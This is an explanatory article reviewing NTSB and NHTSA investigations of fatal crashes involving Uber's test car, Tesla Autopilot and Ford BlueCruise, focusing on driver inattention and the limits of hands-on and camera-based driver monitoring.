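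Volvo later simulated the crash with its own warning and automatic braking systems switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, compared with 0.2 seconds for Uber's alert. Even if the driver had not responded, automatic braking would have avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, replicated the conditions on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

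Uber could have discovered the phone use from its in-car cameras, but supervisors told the NTSB they rarely watched the recordings. The company said managers made random checks, but it could not document how often, and these checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the phone ban. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest, although its disciplinary scheme listed phone use while driving as grounds for dismissal.

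No colleague had reported Vasquez, and she had no disciplinary record. She had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her videos before the crash. Because almost nobody was checking, the lack of complaints is weak evidence that she had been attentive on earlier trips.

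Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and Volvo's warning and braking systems left on. It removed the one-second suppression and allowed emergency braking even when a collision was unavoidable. It also installed a camera system that, when the person behind the wheel looked away for several seconds, sounded a chime and sent a report to their supervisor. Uber told the NTSB that, in a simulation of the crash, its updated software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact.

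### Probable cause and the criminal case

NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed three contributing failures at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
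- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
- a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency

The NTSB named two further factors. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. The Arizona Department of Transportation had not sufficiently overseen automated vehicle testing. Investigators ruled out fatigue and drug impairment in the operator, although nobody had taken a blood sample from her. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

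Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony, and declined to bring criminal charges against Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge, David Garbarino, sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The plea left the offence undesignated, so it could be reclassified as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months without supervision, arguing that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. NHPR reported that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez's only job was to watch the road. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between the two accounts of which phone she was looking at.

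## What did investigators find in the Tesla Autopilot crashes?

The NTSB investigated four crashes between 2016 and 2019 of Teslas running on Autopilot, and none of the drivers braked or steered before impact. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so all four drivers had the same duty to watch the road as Uber's operator.

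NTSB had no recording of where any of the Tesla drivers was looking, whereas Uber's car had filmed its operator. Much of NTSB's evidence about the drivers' attention comes from hands-on detection, which in these cars measured the turning force (torque) a hand applied to the steering wheel. If a car detected no torque for a set time, it displayed a message asking for hands on the wheel, then sounded a chime if the driver ignored it. A driver could satisfy these alerts with a light touch and leave Autopilot in control, so they were not takeover requests.

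| | Williston, May 2016 | Culver City, January 2018 | Mountain View, March 2018 | Delray Beach, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot on without a break before impact | About 6 min | 13 min 48 s | 18 min 55 s | 9.9 s |
| Hands detected | 25 s in 37 min of Autopilot use | 51 s in the last 13 min 48 s | 34 s in the last minute | None in the last 7.7 s |
| Final period with no hands detected | No input of any kind for 1 min 51 s | 3 min 41 s | About 6 s | 7.7 s |
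| Hands-on alerts | 7 messages, 6 followed by a chime | 4 messages, 1 followed by a chime | 2 messages, 1 followed by a chime | None |
| Collision warning | None | 0.49 s before impact | None | None |
| Hazard | Up to 10.4 s of clear view | Fire truck revealed 3 to 4 s before impact | Car steered towards the barrier 5.9 s before impact | Truck began crossing within the last 4 s or so |
| Braking or steering by the driver | None | None | None | None |

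### Williston, Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. Tesla had designed the car's collision warning and automatic braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and neither system responded to the crossing truck.

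The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructed the trip from the car's stored data, which only Tesla had the software to read. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times and once went nearly 6 minutes without detecting them. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and sounded a chime after six of those messages, but never reached the second, louder chime. The driver therefore seems to have responded to each alert in time, holding the wheel for less than four seconds on average before letting go.

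The Tesla driver's last recorded input, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact, set the cruising speed to 74 mph on a road with a 65 mph limit. The road was straight, but a rise to the west of the junction limited the view. The NTSB calculated from the sight distance of 1,132 feet and the car's speed that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The truck was in the Tesla's way for less time than that. A witness driving behind the truck said that the Tesla had already come over the rise when the truck began to turn.

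The NTSB concluded that the driver was inattentive but could not determine why. He had not been drinking, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue or of phone use at the time of the crash. However, his phone and one of his two laptops were too badly damaged to examine conclusively.

### Culver City, California

The second crash injured nobody, so the NTSB could interview the driver. On 22 January 2018, a fire truck with its emergency lights flashing was parked diagonally across the carpool lane of Interstate 405 to protect the scene of an earlier collision. A Model S was following a large vehicle in that lane at about 21 mph. When that vehicle moved right to go around the fire truck, Autopilot no longer detected anything ahead and accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph. The car hit the fire truck at 31 mph.

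According to NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the large vehicle changed lanes 3 to 4 seconds before impact. The car's collision warning came 0.49 seconds before impact, a shorter interval than any average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, so a driver who depended on that warning could not have avoided the crash. Automatic braking did not activate.

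The car detected hands on the wheel for 51 seconds of the last 13 minutes 48 seconds before the crash, and for none of the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. No alert came because the car had slowed below 25 mph in heavy traffic, where Tesla's software allowed 10 minutes without torque on the wheel before the first hands-on alert. At highway speed behind another vehicle, the limit was 3 minutes, so the alert would have come about 40 seconds before the crash.

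The driver told the NTSB that he was drinking coffee and eating a bagel, with one hand resting on his knee and touching the wheel. He said he noticed the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the fire truck. After the crash, he told a police officer that the radio had distracted him, while a witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or other device in his left hand. Phone records ruled out calls and texts but could not show whether he was using an app. These accounts conflict. If he did see the vehicle ahead change lanes, he may have been looking at the road at least briefly and still failed to recognise the hazard.

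### Mountain View, California

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang was driving his Tesla Model X on US Highway 101 when Autosteer turned it left out of its lane and into the gore, the triangular area of pavement between the through lanes and a left-hand exit. The car hit a crash cushion at 71 mph, and Huang died in hospital. The cushion shielded a concrete barrier at the end of the gore, but an earlier crash had already crushed it.

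The car's log, as described in NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), gives the sequence:

- 5.9 seconds before impact, about 560 feet from the barrier, Autosteer turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left. From about this point the car detected no torque from Huang's hands.
- 3.9 seconds before impact, with the car fully inside the gore, the cruise control lost the vehicle it had been following and began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the set speed of 75 mph.
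- No collision warning sounded and the automatic brakes did not activate, because Tesla had not designed either system to detect a crash cushion.

This is a silent failure with an identifiable starting moment, so investigators could have measured Huang's takeover time if he had responded.

The driver, Huang, had probably corrected the same error before, which makes the case unusual. His family and a friend said that Autopilot had steered him towards this gore many times. NTSB examined 15 days of his morning commutes and found two similar events, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times Autosteer turned the car left, and Huang steered it back to the right within 2 seconds. The logs had no location data, so NTSB inferred from his routine that both events happened near the gore. He had also texted a friend on 19 March about nearly hitting the median there.

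Those two corrections are close to the takeover times measured in experiments, and Huang had almost three times as long to respond on the day of the crash. He knew the road, the car and this particular fault. The NTSB concluded that he was most likely distracted by a game on his phone. Phone logs showed that a strategy game was the frontmost app at the time of the crash, and data traffic over the previous 11.5 minutes averaged 204 kilobytes a minute, about what online play uses. The game seemed to need manual input, but investigators could not tell from the logs whether he was holding the phone.

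The logs also showed the game active on his phone, with Autopilot on, during each of his four previous morning commutes. On one of them, on 19 March, the car veered and he corrected the steering within 2 seconds. The game was active at 9:03 that morning, but NTSB's account does not establish whether he was still playing when the car veered.

He had his hands on the wheel far more than the drivers in Williston and Culver City did. During the trip, the car detected torque on the wheel for about two-thirds of the time Autopilot was on. In the last minute it detected his hands three times, for a total of 34 seconds, according to KQED's report on the NTSB's preliminary findings. He had received two messages to put his hands on the wheel and one chime, but ABC7 News reported that these came more than 15 minutes before the crash.

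### Delray Beach, Florida

The fourth crash was much like the first. Before dawn on 1 March 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm's driveway and began to cross US Highway 441. A Model 3 travelling at 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit, passed under its trailer, killing the car's driver. As in Williston, the collision warning and automatic braking did not activate for crossing traffic.

NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the driver switched on Autopilot's cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. About 2 seconds after Autosteer came on, the car stopped detecting his hands. It issued no hands-on alert, because at 69 mph the first alert was due only after about 25 seconds.

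These timings do not fit the explanation that the driver's attention faded during a long automated stretch. He might have switched on Autopilot to do something else, but NTSB found no evidence of what. Phone records showed no call or text, and his wife said he was vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. NTSB attributed his inattention to overreliance on the system.

That conclusion depends heavily on his lack of response. A security camera showed another car passing in front of the truck about 4 seconds before the crash, and the truck started to cross only after that. It was still dark, but the trailer had side lights and reflective tape. NTSB judged from the videos that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action, which is why his lack of response is evidence of inattention. In the Mountain View crash, by contrast, phone logs pointed to distraction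 regardless of what the driver did in the last seconds.

### What hands-on detection can show

NTSB's reports differ on how sensitive the torque measurement was. According to the Williston report, the weight of a driver's hands on the wheel is enough to register, but according to the Mountain View report, hands can rest on the wheel without registering any torque. Different cars and software may explain the discrepancy, but "no hands detected" does not prove that the driver's hands were off the wheel. The Culver City log is therefore compatible with the driver's claim that he kept a light touch on the wheel, and the Mountain View log is compatible with the driver resting a hand on it.

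The length of the gap matters too. Over 3 minutes 41 seconds of motorway driving, the car would probably have detected a driver who was holding the wheel at some point. A gap of 6 or 7.7 seconds is much weaker evidence, since an attentive driver might rest a hand lightly on the wheel for that long. Tesla's software treated gaps of that length as normal.

Alert records are even less direct evidence of whether a driver was holding the wheel. In the Mountain View car, using the turn signal, the cruise control lever or any steering-wheel button restarted the hands-off timer. A long stretch without alerts could therefore mean that the driver was holding the wheel or had only changed the following distance.

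Hands detected on the wheel are also weak evidence of attention. The car detected Huang's hands for more than half of his last minute, while a game was open on his phone. NTSB had already concluded in its Williston report that torque was a poor substitute for measuring engagement, because driving is mainly a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. If the Williston driver touched the wheel each time the car alerted him, he was awake and could respond to a signal within seconds. But his touch would have stopped the alerts whether or not he was watching the road.

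The torque record, together with the steering angle and the brake signal, shows that none of the four drivers tried to turn the wheel in the last seconds. This rules out a late attempt that the car resisted or the impact interrupted. The torque record is poor evidence of why they didn't try.

After each of several crashes, Tesla shortened the time a driver could keep their hands off the wheel before getting an alert. In the Williston car, this could be up to 5 minutes at highway speed. By 2019 it ranged from 60 seconds at 25 mph to 10 seconds at 90 mph. A European regulation that NTSB cited in 2017 required a first warning after 15 seconds. That would still have been too late in Delray Beach and Mountain View, where the cars crashed less than 15 seconds after last detecting the driver's hands. In 2017 NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers find more effective ways to sense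 whether a driver was engaged. The other five replied with their plans. By early 2020 Tesla had not officially responded, although it had given NTSB a diagram of its revised alert timings.

### NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes

Four investigations cannot show how common this pattern was. After the Williston crash, NHTSA opened its first inquiry into Autopilot, covering 43,781 cars. It closed the inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect. NTSB later criticised NHTSA for not thoroughly examining how drivers misused the system.

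In August 2021 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, PE21-020, after a series of Teslas on Autopilot crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. It had identified 16 such crashes by June 2022, when it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA22-002). In the crashes with video, the scene was visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Nine of those 11 cars gave no visual or audible hands-on alert before the final minute leading up to impact, so most of the drivers had apparently been satisfying the car's checks.

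NHTSA also examined a wider set of Autopilot crashes. In 37 of the 43 with detailed logs, the logs recorded hands on the wheel in the last second before the crash. Some of those drivers may have grabbed the wheel on seeing the obstacle, so this figure is weak evidence of what they were doing earlier.

In the 16 emergency-scene crashes, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average, too late to work as a handover. A record of whether Autopilot was on at the moment of impact would therefore miss some relevant crashes. NHTSA's reporting rule includes them by counting any crash in which the system was on within 30 seconds before impact.

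When NHTSA closed the analysis in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489, either because the data were insufficient or because the crash turned out to be irrelevant, for example because another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
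|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds, and in 19 of those for at least 10 seconds. Most of the drivers whose responses NHTSA could assess braked or steered very late or not at all. This is partly a selection effect, because drivers who responded well would usually have avoided crashing and so would not be in the sample.

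The 111 accidental disengagements were a different failure, in which drivers touched the controls, sometimes firmly enough to take over the steering, without realising that the car had stopped steering itself. An experimenter who recorded only the first movement of the wheel could mistake such an input for a successful takeover.

NHTSA concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do and that its controls did not keep them engaged enough. In December 2023, Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts and further checks on drivers. On the day it closed this investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the update worked. Some cars had crashed after getting the update, and drivers could reverse part of it themselves.

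NHTSA later opened two inquiries into Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which also handles city streets. The first, opened in October 2024, followed four crashes in poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. The second, opened in October 2025, concerns reports of cars running red lights or driving into the wrong lane, in some cases with little warning to the driver. Both inquiries cover whether a supervising driver has a fair chance to intervene.

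### Tesla's position and the Benavides verdict

Tesla has consistently held that the driver is responsible. The owner's manual for Huang's Model X contained more than 50 warnings about the limits of Autopilot's features. Before using Autosteer for the first time, an owner had to acknowledge a notice that it did not make the car autonomous and that the driver must keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Soon after Huang's death, according to ABC7 News, Tesla blamed him for not having his hands on the wheel. Tesla settled his family's lawsuit in April 2024, just before the trial.

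Tesla also left drivers to decide where to use the system. Its manual described Autosteer as intended for limited-access highways, but the software allowed it on any road with adequate lane markings, including the roads in Williston and Delray Beach where trucks could cross. Tesla told the NTSB that limits on operating conditions did not apply to a Level 2 system "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

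The NTSB's findings of probable cause named the driver's inattention or lack of response in all four crashes, and each also cited a design that let the driver disengage from driving or monitored engagement poorly. The NTSB blamed the truck drivers in Williston and Delray Beach for failing to yield, and Autopilot in Mountain View for steering into the gore area. It disagreed with Tesla about how much a manufacturer must do about a driver's predictable failure to supervise. Tesla's argument has some force, since each driver had received clear instructions and an attentive one might have prevented the crash. But a warning in a manual does not help in the last seconds before a crash, and detecting hands on the wheel could not show whether the driver was following it.

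A federal jury in Miami heard *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove straight through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

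On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla said it would appeal and asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, leaving the $243 million award in place.

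## What did the driver cameras record before the 2024 Ford BlueCruise crashes?

Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary vehicles at night in early 2024, eight days apart, killing three people. Both cars were in BlueCruise's hands-free mode, and neither driver braked or steered before impact. Unlike the Teslas NTSB had investigated, these cars had a camera pointed at the driver's face, so investigators could check where each driver was looking in the last 5 seconds. The software in both cars had classified the driver as attentive.

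### How the camera monitors a driver

BlueCruise has two modes. In hands-required mode, which works on most roads with clear lane markings, the car checks both the driver's gaze and the torque on the steering wheel. In hands-free mode, which Ford limits to mapped highways and to 80 mph, it checks only the gaze. A camera on top of the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. The software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, instrument panel, infotainment screen or footwells, and counts only the windshield as looking at the road.

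Alerts start once the driver has looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds. A driver looking at the instrument panel gets a message there, and a chime 3 seconds later if they still haven't looked up. A driver looking anywhere else gets the message and the chime together. If neither works, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or a stop.

The 5-second timer normally restarts whenever the camera detects a gaze at the windshield, even one of 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked away for just under 5 seconds and then glanced up for 0.2 seconds would watch the road about 4 percent of the time and never get an alert.

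### San Antonio, Texas

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was returning to Houston on Interstate 10 when his car hit a Honda CR-V that was standing in the centre lane. He was following navigation directions to a charging station, and the car was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. The Honda's driver died. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver to be intoxicated, but NTSB could not determine why he had stopped.

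The Ford alerted its driver to look at the road, with a message and a chime, 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before. He had been looking away for at least 5 seconds before each alert, and possibly for 8, because the log doesn't record which step of the alert sequence produced the chime.

The table gives the camera's record of the last 5 seconds. Its distances assume that the car held its recorded speed.

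| Seconds before impact | Where the driver was looking | Duration | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Infotainment screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Infotainment screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Infotainment screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

NTSB gives two conflicting figures for how long he looked at the road in those 5 seconds. In one passage of its report, it puts the total for the three road glances at no more than 0.4 seconds. In its analysis, it puts the total at about 1 second, which matches the sum of the glances in the table. The 1-second figure is more likely to be right because, added to the 4 seconds he spent looking at the screen, it accounts for the whole 5 seconds. The 0.4-second figure is probably the length of the longest single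 glance, mistakenly reported as the total.

The glance times are also approximate. The unit took five readings a second, so it measured each glance only to about the nearest 0.2 seconds. The final look at the road is a single reading that the impact cut short, and the opening look at the screen may have started before the recording did.

Only the first of the driver's three glances at the road came early enough for braking alone to prevent the crash. Braking hard, at 7.5 metres per second squared, the car needed about 74 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 2.2 seconds at its travelling speed. To stop before hitting the Honda, the driver would have had to brake within about a second of looking back at the screen. After that, he could still have swerved or reduced the impact speed, but the car recorded no attempt to do either.

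The camera's photograph from 2 seconds before impact shows the driver sitting upright with his head turned slightly to the right, as if looking at the screen. His left eye seems to be closed and his right eye partly open. He could have been drowsy or just blinking, and one frame is not enough to tell which. Ford's camera system is not designed to detect drowsiness. NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and he was probably awake, since he was shifting his gaze every second or so.

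NTSB added these looks away to the ones that triggered the alerts and calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road. This is slightly wrong, because the look away that triggered the earlier alert began at least 34 seconds before impact and only about a second of it falls within the last 30. Counting only the last 30 seconds gives 10 to 13 seconds. Both results are minimums, because there is no record of where he was looking for much of the remaining time.

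### Answering an alert without seeing the hazard

Earlier in the trip, more than five and a half minutes before the crash, the car had twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message telling the driver to put his hands on the wheel. Both times it detected his hands within 2 seconds. This was slightly quicker than the average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, although touching the wheel is a simpler task.

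He probably responded to the last alert to look at the road just as quickly. The alert log adds an entry when the driver's gaze or the alert status changes, and its final entry came 6 seconds before impact. NTSB does not say what that entry recorded, but in the Philadelphia car the equivalent entry recorded the driver's eyes returning to the road. If this one did too, he looked up about 2 seconds after the alert and was looking at the screen again within a second.

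As with the Williston driver, his prompt responses to the alerts show that he was awake and could react to a signal. They are weak evidence that he would notice a stopped car, because a brief glance at the road can end an alert. The alerts also gave him no information about the road, since the car issued them based on where he was looking and would have done so on an empty highway.

The last alert came 8 seconds before impact, longer than either time budget in Gold and colleagues' experiment. But the drivers in that experiment knew the signal meant they had to start driving. The San Antonio driver had no reason to think anything was wrong ahead, and he could return to the map after a brief look. His response time to alerts therefore measures only how long he took to look up or touch the wheel. It leaves out recognising a hazard and deciding what to do, which he apparently never did.

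The driver's own account helps little. He told police at the scene, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." About two weeks later he told Ford that he did not recall any alerts and had definitely been paying attention to the road, although he might have glanced at the screen for directions. He may have forgotten the alerts, but the log is better evidence that the car issued them. NTSB later wrote that he had reported "frequently glancing" at the screen, which is stronger than its own notes of what he said. He declined, through his attorney, an interview with the agency.

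### Why the software classified him as attentive

In the last 5 seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the screen for four-fifths of the time, but the software rated him as attentive and not distracted. Its confidence in that rating ranged from medium to high, and it issued no alert.

The timer did not trigger an alert because the driver's longest look away lasted 1.6 seconds, less than a third of the 5-second threshold, and each look at the road restarted the count. All three looks away were also shorter than the 2-second maximum that NHTSA's 2013 guidelines for in-car screens recommend for a single look. The danger was that they were too close together for him to notice that the Honda was not moving. The software did not add up the looks away, so it could not detect this pattern.

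### Philadelphia, Pennsylvania

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 72.4 mph hit a Hyundai Elantra in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius to help. Both men died. The 23-year-old woman driving the Ford had minor injuries and told police that the car had been in "auto drive" mode and travelling at no more than 64 mph.

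Her camera data covers more of the approach:

- Between 1 minute 53 seconds and 1 minute 46 seconds before impact, BlueCruise was not engaged. The log shows her eyes off the road at about 77 mph.
- At 1 minute 43 seconds she was in hands-required mode with her eyes on the road, and 17 seconds later the car was in hands-free mode.
- At 26 seconds the car sounded an alert for looking away. By 23 seconds her eyes were back on the road.
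- For the last 5 seconds the camera recorded her gaze on the windshield without a break, and the software rated her as attentive with high confidence.

In the photograph from 2 seconds before impact, the driver is sitting upright with both eyes open and her forearms apparently resting on the steering wheel. Her left hand is holding a dark object with a straight lower edge, and her thumb is wrapped around it. Most of the object is outside the frame, but it looks like a phone held at the top of the wheel. Her gaze direction alone is therefore misleading, because it would suggest that she was attentive at the end.

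In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested whether the camera could have missed a phone in that position. In a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility in Michigan, a stand-in copied the driver's posture and looked at set points, with and without a phone in his hands. The software classified his gaze as on the windshield when he looked at a phone held above the wheel, upright or sideways. It correctly classified his gaze as on the instruments when he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there.

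The camera points at the driver's face from the steering column, so it cannot see the space between the top of the wheel and the windshield. It can estimate the direction of the driver's gaze but not what the driver is looking at, and a phone held high enough is in the same direction as the road.

The test used one car and one stand-in, a man three inches taller than the driver, so the match was not exact. It shows that she could have been looking at a phone while the camera recorded her eyes on the road, but not that she was. Neither NTSB nor the police could examine her phone, and its call records show nothing after a 5-second call about nine minutes before the crash. NTSB also suggested that she held the phone there to avoid alerts. That is plausible after the alert at 26 seconds, but a single photograph cannot show when or why she raised the phone.

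### Why Philadelphia cannot isolate the effect of automation

The driver was very probably drunk. A hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre in her blood serum about three and a half hours after the crash. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so NTSB divided the result by 1.2, which gives 0.105. It then added back the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 per hour, for an estimate of 0.14 to 0.19. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. The estimate assumes that she had absorbed all the alcohol by the time she crashed. A separate blood test found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment, but nobody documented when that sample was taken.

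She was also driving about 27 mph over the limit, which shortened the time the Elantra was in view. A car that swerved out of her lane may have hidden it for part of that time. NTSB listed alcohol, phone use, overreliance on automation and speed as "potentially interacting factors" but did not estimate how much each contributed.

It is impossible to tell from one crash whether BlueCruise contributed to it. A driver that impaired, looking at a phone at 72 mph, could easily hit a stopped car without automation. BlueCruise may have made it easier for her to look at a phone, because it kept the car steady in its lane. It may also have prevented her from drifting into another vehicle earlier in the trip. If the log entries from before she engaged BlueCruise are accurate, she was looking away from the road while steering the car herself, which would suggest that her inattention did not begin with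 the automation. But those entries may be unreliable, because Ford designed the camera to monitor drivers while BlueCruise is on.

The San Antonio crash is the better case for studying how someone responds under partial automation. Police who assessed the driver at the scene found no signs of intoxication, although nobody tested his blood, and he was only about 5 mph over the limit. But the data doesn't show that BlueCruise was the reason he was distracted, since drivers look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too. NTSB attributed his distraction to overreliance partly because he knew the system well. He had bought the car new, and it had covered almost 12,000 miles.

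### How the European requirements compare

NTSB compared Ford's monitoring with what the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), a safety-rating body, requires for its top ratings. NTSB cites the October 2025 version of those requirements, which came more than three years after Ford designed these cars, so the comparison is better evidence of what was possible by then than of what Ford neglected during design.

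| Driver's behaviour | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted; a 0.2-second look at the road restarts the timer | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30; only a 2-second look at the road restarts the count |
| Phone held at the upper part of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

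Under the European rules, the San Antonio driver's last alert for a long look away would have come at least 2 seconds earlier. The rule on repeated glances might have triggered another alert, but only if he had not kept his eyes on the road for 2 seconds at a stretch, and the log does not show that. Additional alerts may not have helped much, because he had apparently responded to the ones he got and then looked back at the screen. Detecting a phone would have addressed the Philadelphia case more directly.

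In the last half-minute before these crashes, the driver cameras detected three long looks away from the road, two in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. NTSB considers Ford's design an improvement on systems that check only steering-wheel torque.

Neither car's collision system applied the brakes. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, and their confidence in the detection was 0, while automatic braking requires a confidence of 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but it does not record whether the warning sounded. The San Antonio car never requested automatic braking. NTSB writes that the collision warning began to engage only in Philadelphia, but the unit that would have logged a warning in the San Antonio car had stored nothing about the crash, so the evidence that there was no warning is weak.

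### Probable causes and recommendations

In March 2026 the NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond to the Honda because he was distracted, "likely from the in-vehicle navigation system". It attributed the distraction to his overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. It also found that the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, contributed to the crash.

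In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, which cannabis may have worsened, and distraction, likely from her phone. NTSB attributed the distraction to her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. It listed two contributing factors, her speed and Ford's decision not to tie BlueCruise to the company's speed-limiting feature, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control. That feature reads speed-limit signs, but drivers can leave it off, and when on it allows up to 20 mph over the limit. NTSB also found weaknesses in driver monitoring but did not list them as a cause of either crash.

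NTSB made six new recommendations. Two are for Ford and apply only to new vehicles, so they would not change the cars already on the road:

- **Driver monitoring.** Warn drivers whose short looks away add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and time the alerts to keep eyes-off-road periods short.
- **BlueCruise.** Keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use (drivers can currently turn it off), and set speed tolerances that suit the system's abilities and the road.

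In three of the recommendations, NTSB asks NHTSA to require comparable driver monitoring in every new Level 2 car, automatic notification of the manufacturer after a crash, and a record of what the automation was doing. In the sixth, it asks the Department of Transportation for guidelines on how manufacturers should design Level 2 systems.

Ford was a formal party to both investigations, and its representatives told NTSB that they would not expect current camera-and-radar braking systems to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. They said the company's caution about false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry. The owner's manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but it does not say that above 65 mph the cruise control will not slow for a stationary vehicle. Even if the San Antonio driver had read the manual closely, he would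 not have known that avoiding the Honda depended entirely on him.

NHTSA has done research on driver monitoring but has not set a standard. In 2020, NTSB asked it to develop one with SAE International. In July 2025, NHTSA staff, including members of its defects office, told NTSB that SAE had shown little interest and that the agency could write a standard alone. NHTSA presented initial results that November. But in 2025 it also dropped a plan to consider adding automation data to the federal rules for event data recorders.

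## Would an attentive driver have had time to respond?

In the seven crashes that NTSB investigated, the hazard was in view for about 3 to 12 seconds. No driver braked before impact, and the only one who steered did so 0.02 seconds before it.

| Crash | Time the hazard was in view | Collision warning | Driver's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, May 2016 | 7 to 10.4 s | None | None |
| Culver City, January 2018 | 3 to 4 s | 0.49 s before impact | None |
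| Tempe, March 2018 | 5.6 s from first detection, 3.9 s from the end of a curve | 0.2 s before impact | Steered 0.02 s before impact, braked 0.7 s after it |
| Mountain View, March 2018 | 5.9 s from when the car steered towards the barrier | None | None |
| Delray Beach, March 2019 | About 4 s at most, from when the truck began to cross | None | None |
| San Antonio, February 2024 | About 12 s | None recorded | None |
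| Philadelphia, March 2024 | About 5 s, less if another car hid the hazard | Requested in the last 0.2 s, may not have sounded | None |

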